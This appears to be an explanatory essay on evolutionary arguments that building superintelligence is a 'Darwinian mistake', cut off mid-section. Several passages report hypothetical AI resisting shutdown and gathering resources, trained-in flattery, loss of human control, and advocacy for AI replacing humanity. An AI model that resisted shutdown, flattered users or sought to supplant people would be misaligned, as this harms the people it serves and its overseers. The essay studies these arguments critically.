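# Is Building a Smarter Successor a Darwinian Mistake? Evolutionary Arguments About Superintelligence

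## What is the argument that building a smarter successor is a Darwinian mistake?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people who build a machine more intelligent than themselves make a basic evolutionary mistake. Species rarely do well beside a more capable competitor, they reason, so a species that tries to build one is working against its own survival. This successor argument is older than the electronic computer. In related arguments, some authors treat the human brain as evidence that high intelligence is possible, some expect natural selection to act on AI systems, and others compare evolution with the way engineers train those systems.

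The subject returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, spoke of "a new artificial species" that would obey a handful of people if the companies succeed in controlling it.

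In its popular form the argument is a story about apes. The Taipei Times (2024) gave a typical version, in which the forebears of today's gorillas produced the human line through a fluke of evolution some 10 million years ago. Humans were physically weaker but developed much larger brains, and they came to dominate the world while gorillas slid to its margins. People who develop AI now risk doing on purpose what those ancestors did by accident. As biology this is loose, since gorillas did not produce humans (the two descend from a common ancestor) and no ape had a decision to make. The reasoning underneath can do without the story, and it has four premises:

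1. People can build machines well above human intelligence.
2. Intelligence is what gave humans power over other species.
3. Machines well above human intelligence would compete with humans for control or resources.
4. The makers of such machines could not reliably shape or restrain them.

Therefore building them is an error, by the standard of the makers' own survival.

### What the premises claim

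The machine in question is a superintelligence, an intellect much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it beats people only at arithmetic. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term common, distinguished three forms: a mind much faster than ours, a group of many minds working together, and a mind that thinks better than ours. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, objected that speed alone does not make something intelligent. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, set a higher bar when he gave CBS News the example of an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together.

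Whether anyone can build such a thing is in dispute. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denied that Anthropic or OpenAI can. He wrote that nobody knows how to build such machines or even whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key inventions are still needed. Most of this concerns who could build one and when, and the premise does not specify a date. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) had already defended Bostrom on this point, citing his statement that his case does not depend on a breakthrough being near. Newport's doubt about whether such machines are possible does bear on the premise. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* countered that doubt, finding no discernible principle that would rule out an AI more intelligent than any living person, though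 the absence of a known barrier is weaker evidence than a demonstration.

What anyone should do about the conclusion depends partly on how soon superintelligence could arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and expects catastrophe if such AI arrives this decade.

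The argument moves from a premise about human power in the past to a conclusion about machines. It assumes that intelligence would give machines the same advantage over humans that it gave humans over other animals. People who tell the gorilla story tend to leave this assumption unstated.

A smarter successor would compete with humans only if it had a motive to, or behaved as if it did. Wilks complained that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence would get final values hostile to humans, and suggested that it might as easily revere its makers, as most religions revere a creator. Bostrom's reply, in effect, is that hostility is unnecessary, because a system with a harmless goal, such as winning a game, could still find it useful to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different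 final goals would find the same means useful.

The last premise concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. Kokotajlo thinks the companies cannot align or control even their present systems, and that future ones will be smarter and harder to understand. If alignment works, the argument fails, because a more capable machine whose aims match its makers' would not compete with them.

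The argument is more fragile than it sounds because it needs all four premises to be true. Suppose a reader gives the first a probability of 0.9, the second 0.8, and the other two 0.6 each, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four are true is then about 0.26, so a reader can think each premise more likely than not and still doubt that all four are true. These numbers are only an illustration, but the argument can call building a smarter successor a mistake without predicting that its builders will lose out to it, because even a one-in-four chance of that is a bad risk unless the prize is very large.

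### A claim older than computers

The phrase "Darwinian mistake" has no clear author, but the idea goes back at least to 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June that year, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler observed that machinery had developed far faster than any animal or plant, and wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" as masters of the earth. He supposed that people would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

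He did not think this would be unpleasant. People generally treat their animals kindly, he wrote, and the machines would have more reason to be kind because they would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. Then he reversed himself and called for the destruction of every machine. If that was already impossible, he added, the servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, but the letter contains both the argument and one of the best objections to it, that a successor has an interest in keeping us if it cannot reproduce without us.

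Alan Turing knew Butler's work. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) supposed that machines able to learn from experience would soon outstrip their teachers. They would not die, and they could sharpen one another's wits. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing based this on how fast machines might learn, not on the fate of other species. In another passage from the same year, which Wilks quotes, he considered keeping the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then humans should feel humbled as a species.

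I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, proposed a mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He also included the premise about restraint, writing that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

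Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the comparison with competing species to prominence. "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," he wrote in his 1999 book *Robot*. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the sentence a year later in a widely read essay for *Wired*, and it has circulated as a warning ever since. Moravec himself looked forward to superior robots and thought of them as humanity's offspring.

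Bostrom brought these strands together in 2014, writing that humans facing an intelligence explosion "are like small children playing with a bomb". In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) judged his fears to be, in their simplest form, the evolutionary fear of a smarter competitor, and noted that he sometimes compares humans with gorillas. Wilks made the opposite complaint, that Bostrom's thinking has nothing to do with evolutionary adaptation. He argued that a life form with the fixed goals Bostrom gives a superintelligence would not last long in a changing world. Both readings are partly right. Bostrom borrows an illustration from evolution, but his reasons for expecting conflict come from an analysis of goals and means that does not depend on evolutionary theory.

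Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the comparison its current name in *Human Compatible* (2019). His "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" beside machines much more intelligent than they are. Russell presented it as a problem for engineers and left open the possibility that they can solve it.

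### Natural selection and the training of a network

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. *The unlearned lessons of evolution* (Masley, 2026) calls it an almost tautological observation that copies vary a little and the variants that replicate best become more common. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, now called Lewontin's conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents in the respects in which individuals differ, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Selection occurs wherever all three hold. None of these conditions requires genes or flesh, so computer programs could in principle meet them.

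Small differences are enough. Imagine a strain of bacteria that makes up 1% of a population and leaves 1.1 copies for every copy that the common strain leaves. The ratio of the rare strain to the common one starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation:

ratio after *t* generations = (1/99) × 1.1^*t*

After 49 generations the rare strain is in the majority, although nothing directed the process toward that result. If an antibiotic then harms this strain more than the other, so that the factor drops to 0.9, the same bacteria dwindle. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves in a given environment. It therefore depends on both the variant and the environment, and it is not the same as strength, complexity or intelligence.

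That definition supports an objection by Kelly (2017), a technology writer, to how many people picture superintelligence. They imagine minds on a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and AI about to climb past. Kelly considers this as mythical as the old ladder of evolution, on which fish improved into reptiles and reptiles into mammals. He is right that natural selection produces no such ranking. But a successor could still beat humans at the particular things human control depends on, such as planning, persuasion and invention, which is all the successor argument requires.

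Engineers produce modern AI systems by a different procedure. A neural network is a formula containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers feed it an example, measure how far the output falls from the desired one, calculate which way to shift each parameter to shrink the error, and shift them all slightly. In symbols,

new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the error

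A network with one parameter, *w*, can show the steps. It multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 1, and the engineers want it to output 6 when the input is 2. The first output is 2, which is 4 too low. With squared error as the measure and a step size of 0.05, the rule moves *w* to 1.8, then to 2.28, and after more repetitions close to 3, where the error is zero. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns by the same rule to predict the next word of a text, using billions of parameters and an enormous amount of writing. Further training then reinforces the answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the step size, but they don't choose the final values of the parameters and can work out only part of what those values do.

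### Precedent, process and model

Writers on superintelligence put evolution to three different uses, often within a few pages.

People first use evolution as a precedent. The reasoning is that something happened in the history of life, so it could happen again with machines. The gorilla story and Moravec's sentence about superior competitors are both examples. The brain is a more hopeful precedent. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Ceglowski set out Bostrom's case in order to attack it, and the first premise he listed was that thinking minds exist. Evolution made at least one, so it is possible to make a thinking mind out of matter.

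Another argument treats evolution as a process, with natural selection acting on the AI systems themselves. Butler had an early version of this idea when he remarked that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition among developers does the selecting. The Hungarian biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller, with the AI researcher Luc Steels, have warned of evolvable AI, systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They point out, as Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar kutatók szerint hamarosan megjelenhet az evolúcióra képes mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reported, that harm of this sort does not require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates mammals very effectively.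 The process argument is therefore separate from the successor argument, and it can succeed even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

This argument uses evolution as a model for AI training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, they argue that training reinforces whatever mechanism most easily produces useful behaviour, and may build in drives that nobody intended. Their example is flattery. Training often rewarded language models for pleasing the user, and the models seem to have acquired something like an impulse to flatter, comparable to a squirrel's instincts. The claim is that evolution and training produce similar surprises because both make step-by-step improvements based only on results. It doesn't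 assume that AI systems reproduce or compete.

### A test for the analogies

All of these are analogies, and an analogy supports a conclusion only if the two cases share the causes that produced the outcome. According to Khatchadourian, early AI researchers saw no reason in theory why a machine could not surpass the brain, much as a jet can outfly a falcon. Falcons were good evidence that heavy objects can fly, because moving air lifts a wing whether it is made of bone or aluminium. But falcons hunt pigeons because they get hungry, and jets don't, so nobody expects a jet to hunt.

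Gorillas lost control of their surroundings because humans were far better at planning, cooperating and making tools, because evolution had made humans want land and meat, and because gorillas had no influence over what humans would be like. A superintelligence might well have a similar advantage in planning. Whether it would have similar wants depends on how it gets its goals, and humans would be as helpless as the gorillas only if engineers had as little influence on their machines as apes had on early humans. The story therefore lends some support to the premise that intelligence brings power, but anyone who uses it to show that a superintelligence would compete with humans and escape their control is assuming what the argument has to prove.

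The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich apply much the same test to the process argument. Boudry's popular essay *The Selfish Machine* argues that the danger depends on whether the machine evolved by natural selection. He reasons that organisms tend to be selfish because selection is brutally competitive, and that people project that history onto machines that do not share it. The academic paper of the same title adds that people with foresight can select for docility, but if AI systems go feral, copying themselves and competing without human control of their reproduction, the process that made organisms selfish would apply to them too, and they would pose the same danger.

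Biologists have reason to be impatient with arguments that skip this step. PZ Myers, in Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026), accused AI advocates of using his field's concepts in a crude and mangled way. His criticism is fair when an argument borrows an outcome from nature but ignores the mechanism that produced it. Rejecting such an analogy removes the support it gave, but doesn't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. A machine with no evolutionary past might still gather resources and resist being switched off for the reasons Bostrom gives, and those reasons have to be judged separately from the gorilla analogy.

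## By what standard would it be a mistake?

A mistake is a failure to achieve some aim, and natural selection has no aims. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg, who studies how populations evolve, calls the common view that selection at least makes a species stronger over time simply false. Selection acts on individuals, or more exactly on genes, and what helps an individual can be disastrous for its species. So anyone who calls building a smarter successor a Darwinian mistake has to say which loss counts. It could be a loss to the makers' genes, the human species, human culture, or whatever people actually care about, and a machine that benefits one of these may harm another.

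### Genes

If genes set the standard, an act is a mistake when it lowers the actor's inclusive fitness, meaning success in passing on one's genes, counting effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a formula in 1964. Selection favours helping another individual when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that a gene in the helper has a copy in the recipient through recent common descent. It is 1/2 between parent and child or between full siblings, 1/8 between first cousins, and 0 between strangers.

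Suppose a mother devotes so much to raising one gifted daughter that she has one child fewer than she otherwise would, so *c* = 1. With *r* = 1/2, selection favors her help only if the daughter has more than two extra children because of it. Three extra children give 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, while one gives only 0.5, so selection would work against the help. The daughter's intelligence does not appear in the formula and matters only if it changes how many children someone has. She may surpass her mother and take over the family farm, but this does not reduce her mother's genetic success, because the daughter carries half her mother's genes.

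A machine has no genes from its maker, so *r* = 0 and the left side of the formula is zero, even if the machine fills the galaxy with copies of itself. It can add to its maker's inclusive fitness only as a plough or a vaccine does, by helping the maker or the maker's relatives to raise more children. Suppose an engineer has one fewer child because she builds a machine, but the medicines it discovers let each of her three siblings raise one more. The sum of *rb* for the siblings is 3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she gave up, so the machine was worth building. If the machine instead leaves each sibling with two fewer children, the sum is −3 and building it was a mistake.

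Nobody can call a superintelligence a mistake by this standard without estimating what it would do to living people. Suppose it would increase the number of its maker's descendants by a fifth if all went well, and leave none if it went badly. The expected number of descendants would stay the same if the chance of disaster were one in six, since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. Hamilton's rule does not provide an estimate of that chance.

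The evolutionary argument does answer one popular reassurance, that parents have always raised children who might surpass them. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes the novelist David Brin as saying that every human generation makes new beings that start out less intelligent than itself. But the inclination to help clever children spread because parents who had it left more copies of their own genes. A machine that took the child's place would not pass those genes on. Children also need the same food and air as their parents and usually grow up attached to them. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence*, a reader replying to Hanson, an economist who welcomes AI successors, adds that people may differ from their ancestors in values but seldom have both the power and the desire to exterminate them.

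### Success that ruins the species

The best biological case for the word "mistake" concerns the species. Selection can favour a trait at every step and still wipe out the population that has it. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, define evolutionary suicide as adaptation that leaves a once healthy population unable to survive. It requires a sudden collapse, so a population that declines steadily to extinction is dying out by some other mechanism.

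A small model shows how this can happen. Let *N* be the size of a population as a share of the most its habitat can hold. Suppose births per head are *N*(1 − *N*), a number that is low when animals are too scarce to find mates and low again when they are too crowded to feed. Deaths per head are *d*. The population holds steady when births equal deaths:

*N*(1 − *N*) = *d*, so *N* = (1 + √(1 − 4*d*)) / 2

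(The equation has a second, smaller solution, but a population does not settle there.) With *d* at 0.16, the population fills 0.8 of the habitat. Suppose that aggressive animals take enough food from their neighbours to leave more young than placid ones do, while the fighting raises the death rate for all. Aggression spreads and *d* gradually rises. At 0.24 the population still fills 0.6 of the habitat, and at 0.25 it fills half. Above 0.25 the equation has no solution, and the population falls from half the habitat's capacity to nothing, even though at no stage would an aggressive animal have left more young by being placid.

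*Averting evolutionary suicide from the tragedy of the commons* (Lansing, Chung and colleagues, 2022) treats such a collapse as an extreme example of the tragedy of the commons. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's version, herders share a pasture. Suppose there are ten of them, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 2, which all ten share equally. An owner who adds an animal gains 1 and loses only 0.2, so every herder adds one. Each herder's share of the damage from all ten animals is then 2, so each ends up with 1 − 2 = −1.

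Something similar happens among organisms that cannot reason about it. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) describes a bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells join together to build a structure that releases spores. Mutant cells that don't help build it make more spores than ordinary cells, so they spread, and the population can die out when too few builders remain. Most such conflicts don't wipe out the population. Trees grow tall largely because their neighbours do, and although a forest of short trees would be more productive, the tall forest survives.

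Biologists understand well how evolutionary suicide can happen, but nobody knows how often it does in nature. As Rankin and colleagues point out, a collapse tends to destroy the population that a biologist would need to study. In *Evolutionary suicide*, Parvinen (2005) offers the process as an alternative explanation for extinctions that people usually blame on a changing environment, but the evidence he reviews consists of models.

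Companies racing to build a superintelligence are in some ways like the herders. The winner would collect much of the profit while everyone would bear the risk, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on gains little safety by stopping. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected superintelligence to take power from humans permanently. He did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative. *Being Against Handoverism*, by TheZvi, quotes Teslo as saying that some people in the San Francisco AI world want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

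The comparison breaks down because people, unlike bacteria, can foresee the outcome and make agreements. Rankin and colleagues think foresight and communication should put solutions within human reach, and they endorse Hardin's remedy of coercion that everyone has agreed to. Workers in some insect species do something crudely similar when they eat the eggs other workers lay, which removes the advantage of laying them. A law or treaty could likewise remove the advantage of racing. The incentives also differ, because a herder profits while the pasture declines, but a developer whose machine kills everyone keeps nothing. A company convinced of the danger would therefore have a selfish reason to hold back. Racing makes sense only to people who doubt the danger or believe somebody else will bring it about anyway. Evidence could remove that doubt, and an agreement people trust could change that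 belief.

That is a reason for hope, though not a large one. People have the foresight that bacteria lack, but they still fished the North Atlantic cod to collapse. Enforcing a rule burdens the enforcer and benefits everyone, so each party would rather leave the job to others. Humans also lack two checks found elsewhere in nature. Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, calls kin selection the most widely discussed of them. It follows from Hamilton's rule, since an animal that takes from its relatives harms carriers of its own genes, but rival companies have no such tie. The other check is extinction. Species with ruinous conflicts die out sooner, so the survivors tend to have defences against cheats. This process takes many species and many extinctions, so it can't work on humans, who are a single species.

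### Machines as descendants

A culture can outlive the people who made it, and some writers conclude that humanity could live on in its machines. Moravec called these machines "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. Hanson took up the phrase in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) and reversed the successor argument. He wrote that future AIs are our descendants, not a rival species, and that fighting one's descendants because they seem strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

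Hanson means "descendants" literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he counts a later thing as a descendant of an earlier one if the earlier one caused it to exist, or to become similar, and it tends to cause more of the same. This can happen through genes or through copied behaviour, which Hanson thinks has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. By this definition, a novel has descendants if it leads other authors to write similar novels. A kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles forward also has descendants, although friction soon stops them. He says the descendants most worth favouring inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to qualify because they are already absorbing almost everything they can from human culture.

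This broad definition of "descendant" gets around the zero relatedness between humans and AIs in Hamilton's rule, which counts only genes. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) accuses Hanson of missing a basic distinction, and a reader of his later post objected that few evolutionary biologists would stretch the word so far. The definition is harmless as long as nobody infers too much from it. But Hanson's own list counts harm to other descendants against a candidate. Human children are descendants too, by genes and by culture, so machines that displaced them would fail his test. The first advanced AIs would also share the world with the people who made them, so they could be both heirs and competitors.

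Inheritance can also be partial. A machine may learn calculus, case law and poetry without coming to care whether its makers' children thrive. Similarly, a conqueror can learn a people's language and keep their libraries while destroying the people. The conqueror would be their cultural descendant in Hanson's sense, but the conquered would gain little from that. Calling machines our children does not settle whether they will acquire humane values along with human knowledge, which is the alignment problem.

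Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), argues for succession without relying on ancestry. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans enhanced by AI.

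Sutton expects much the same events as someone who dreads a successor, but he recommends a different attitude to them. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, one to meet with courage and pride. He told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as something horrifying. But the first step in his argument describes present politics, not a law of nature. If people can change that, succession is not inevitable, and they can still sensibly ask whether it would be a mistake.

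Patel accepted all four steps but disputed Sutton's attitude toward succession. He said kinship is little reason to welcome a successor, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He added that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a sensible person would have asked which kind to expect. Good parents try to raise honest children without planning their careers, and he thought developers could try something similar. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but he also said that change should be voluntary. That is a large concession, because a succession that most people opposed would fail that condition.

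Sutton's view is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's. Sutton thinks the universe is passing from an age of replication to an age of design, in which AIs may design other AIs without copying anything. Each redesign could remove more of what the machines had taken from humans, until little remained of the resemblance that made them descendants by Hanson's definition.

### From "evolution favours" to "we ought"

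Some people go further and want AI to replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to take their place. Sigal Samuel's Vox article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes, citing Faggella, that some supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the term "AI successionism" leaves out people who would rather become the new species than be replaced by it.

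Writers who appeal to the direction of evolution need to explain why anyone should follow it. David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says he used to believe in replacement. He still expects machines to surpass humans in nearly every way that matters, but he objects that machines being able to replace people does not mean they should. The philosopher David Hume had made the more general complaint by 1740 that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. In 1903 G. E. Moore applied a similar criticism to evolutionary ethics, arguing that "more evolved" does not mean "better".

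Hanson wrote that natural selection "just does not approve" of people who favour their own generation over later ones. Even if he is right about what selection favours, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to act accordingly. That would require the further premise that people ought to do whatever selection favours, which hardly anyone accepts when it is stated on its own. A male langur monkey that takes over a troop kills the infants his predecessor fathered. Selection can explain this behaviour, but nobody thinks the explanation would justify a human stepfather doing the same.

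The same reasoning counts against the successor argument. If selection weeds out creatures that create their own replacements, that doesn't show that creating one is wrong, or even foolish. People already reject fitness as their standard. Couples who could raise six children use contraception and have two, or none. Others adopt, at great expense, a stranger's child whose genetic relatedness to them (*r*) is about zero. These choices are serious errors by the standard of genetic fitness, but few of the people who make them would consider them mistakes.

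A better case for replacement starts from morality. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Eric Dietrich argued that evolution has left humans prone to abuse, rape and discrimination, and that moral education will not cure them. He proposed building machines with only the good parts of human nature, after which humans should "exit, stage left". Since he blames evolution for these faults, he is hardly using it as the measure of success. A milder proposal from Forethought, a research group, is to hand control to AIs that reflect on moral arguments, on the grounds that they are likely to be wiser and more virtuous than people.

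Dietrich's argument has the moral premise that the appeal to evolution lacks, but it ignores the people who are already alive. A morally better successor may well improve the world, but that gives it no right to displace them. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They would turn to a successor only if something such as climate change or an incurable virus had already brought humanity close to extinction. Forethought's proposal does not require anyone to die, but it is open to Teslo's complaint that even the optimistic plans leave humans little room to decide their own future.

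The remaining standard is what people value. Most want to stay alive, to see their children grow up, and to have some say in how they live. Evolution probably explains why these wishes are so common, but that does not make them less worth respecting. By this standard, building a superintelligence is a mistake if it puts these things at serious risk for a benefit that does not justify the risk, or without the consent of the people who would bear it. Evolutionary biology cannot determine how much anyone should care about that, but it may help predict what happens to the less capable party when a more capable one arrives.

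## What has happened to other animals beside a more capable species?

Gorillas are the usual example because they are strong, intelligent and closely related to humans, yet people decide how much forest they have. Stuart Russell's gorilla problem is about that dependence, and he claims less with it than many who repeat it. He worries about a machine that draws on more information and looks further ahead than people can, in pursuit of an objective that people gave it. In a New York Times article, reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he dismissed the robot that becomes conscious and turns on humans as a Hollywood plot. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell points out that it is hard to state an objective completely and correctly, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective and therefore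 defer to people.

The case of the gorillas is relevant to the second premise of the successor argument, that humans gained power over other species because of their intelligence. There is a good deal of evidence about this historical claim.

### Gorilla numbers

Mountain gorillas are the encouraging case. Surveyors found only 242 in the Virunga mountains in 1981, the lowest count there. CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) reported a census count of 604, which is growth of about 2.7% a year. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Census Results Announced* (2019) put the world total at 1,063, including at least 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. The results of a newer census have not yet been published, but a Ugandan wildlife official said in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026)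 that preliminary data show another increase.

Grauer's gorillas, which live only in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, have declined by roughly 60% in about 20 years, and fewer than 7,000 remain. These figures come from an assessment described in Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The assessors considered threats including mining, farming, armed conflict and disease. They found that Grauer's gorillas had held steady in a few places where local communities manage the forest, and that the gains of both subspecies of eastern gorilla could quickly reverse if protection stopped.

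Western lowland gorillas are far more numerous, at roughly 360,000 in 2013, though they were also declining. WWF's *Largest ever study of gorillas and chimpanzees finds more than expected* reported a third more than earlier estimates because of better counting, not population growth. Gorillas breed slowly. Robbins, Manguette and colleagues (2022), in *Population dynamics of western gorillas at Mbeli Bai*, followed one population in a Congolese national park for 25 years while it grew from 101 to 226. Excluding newcomers from elsewhere, growth was 0.7% a year, with a margin of error that included zero.

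So gorillas have survived the encounter with a superior competitor, which Moravec said species almost never do. But they have done much worse on Russell's question about control. Their numbers depend on what people do about forests, guns and tourism, and they had no say in the decline or the recovery. Uganda gives villagers near the gorillas a share of the income from visitors, and Xinhua quotes the same official crediting such measures for the growth.

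### The weight of the world's mammals

One species may be unlucky, so ecologists also compare whole groups by weight. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated the carbon in all living things. Livestock held about 0.1 billion tonnes, humans 0.06 and wild mammals 0.007, or about 4% of the three combined. *The global biomass of wild mammals*, a 2023 paper by Lior Greenspoon, Milo and colleagues, measures live weight instead. It puts livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million, whales and other marine mammals at 40 million, and all wild land mammals at only about 20 million.

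Greenspoon's team then estimated, in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while humans and domesticated mammals together weigh about 1,100 million.

These are rough figures. Another group, led by Luca Santini, estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species from local population densities. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) replied that ten species made up about 85% of that weight, and that the method implied far more animals than specialists think exist. Even on Santini's figure, livestock would outweigh those wild species by about eleven to one. Estimates for the distant past are even less certain. Our World in Data reports that wild mammals declined by roughly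 85% over 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that many people ignore the uncertainty in such baselines when they cite them.

Through farming, humans made the total weight of land mammals several times larger than it had ever been, yet wild mammals still lost most of what they had. The growth protected only the animals people wanted to eat or keep, and few people would want to live as a farmed pig does. This is a counterexample to the assumption, sometimes made by people who expect superintelligence to make everyone rich, that a bigger total protects the weaker party.

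### Mammoths, hunters and climate

The losses began long before farming. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues reckoned in 2004 that at least 97 of some 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of large animals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. "Large" here means over 44 kilograms, and most of the victims were mammals. The losses were very uneven:

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Arrival of people |
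|---|---|---|
| Africa | about 20% | humans evolved there |
| Eurasia | about 35% | early humans over a million years ago |
| North America | about 72% | at least 15,000 years ago |
| South America | about 83% | about 15,000 years ago |
| Australia | about 88% | at least 50,000 years ago |

Beginning in the 1960s, the geologist Paul Martin argued from this pattern that hunters caused the extinctions. Animals in Africa had evolved alongside humans and had time to become wary of them, while those in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters all at once. Ground sloths in the Caribbean, which people reached later, outlived their mainland relatives by more than 5,000 years. The large animals that died out had also survived many earlier shifts between ice ages and warm periods.

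Even modest hunting could have wiped out the mammoths. Suppose a population of a million could grow by at most 3% a year and people killed 5% a year. The population would shrink by 2% a year, halve in 34 years, and fall below 100 in under five centuries. No hunter would have noticed a 2% change, and hunters who could live on deer and fish could have kept killing mammoths even after they grew scarce.

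Others blame the climate. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer accept only about 15 sites in North America where people clearly killed or butchered the vanished animals. Nearly all of those sites involve mammoths or mastodons, although more than 30 genera disappeared. In 2021 Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt compared North American radiocarbon dates and found that the numbers of large animals followed temperature, not the size of the human population. I think most specialists would now agree that the worldwide pattern is hard to explain without people, but they still dispute how much people contributed to the extinctions on each continent.

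Where hunters were responsible for mammoths dying out, they killed them for food rather than competing with them for grass. That shows the power of tools and teamwork, but it differs from the competition Moravec had in mind.

### When North America met South America

Moravec's own example predates humans. In *Robot*, he described how South America's marsupials, pouched mammals like those of Australia, lived in isolation until the Isthmus of Panama rose. He wrote that northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems then crossed it and wiped out almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

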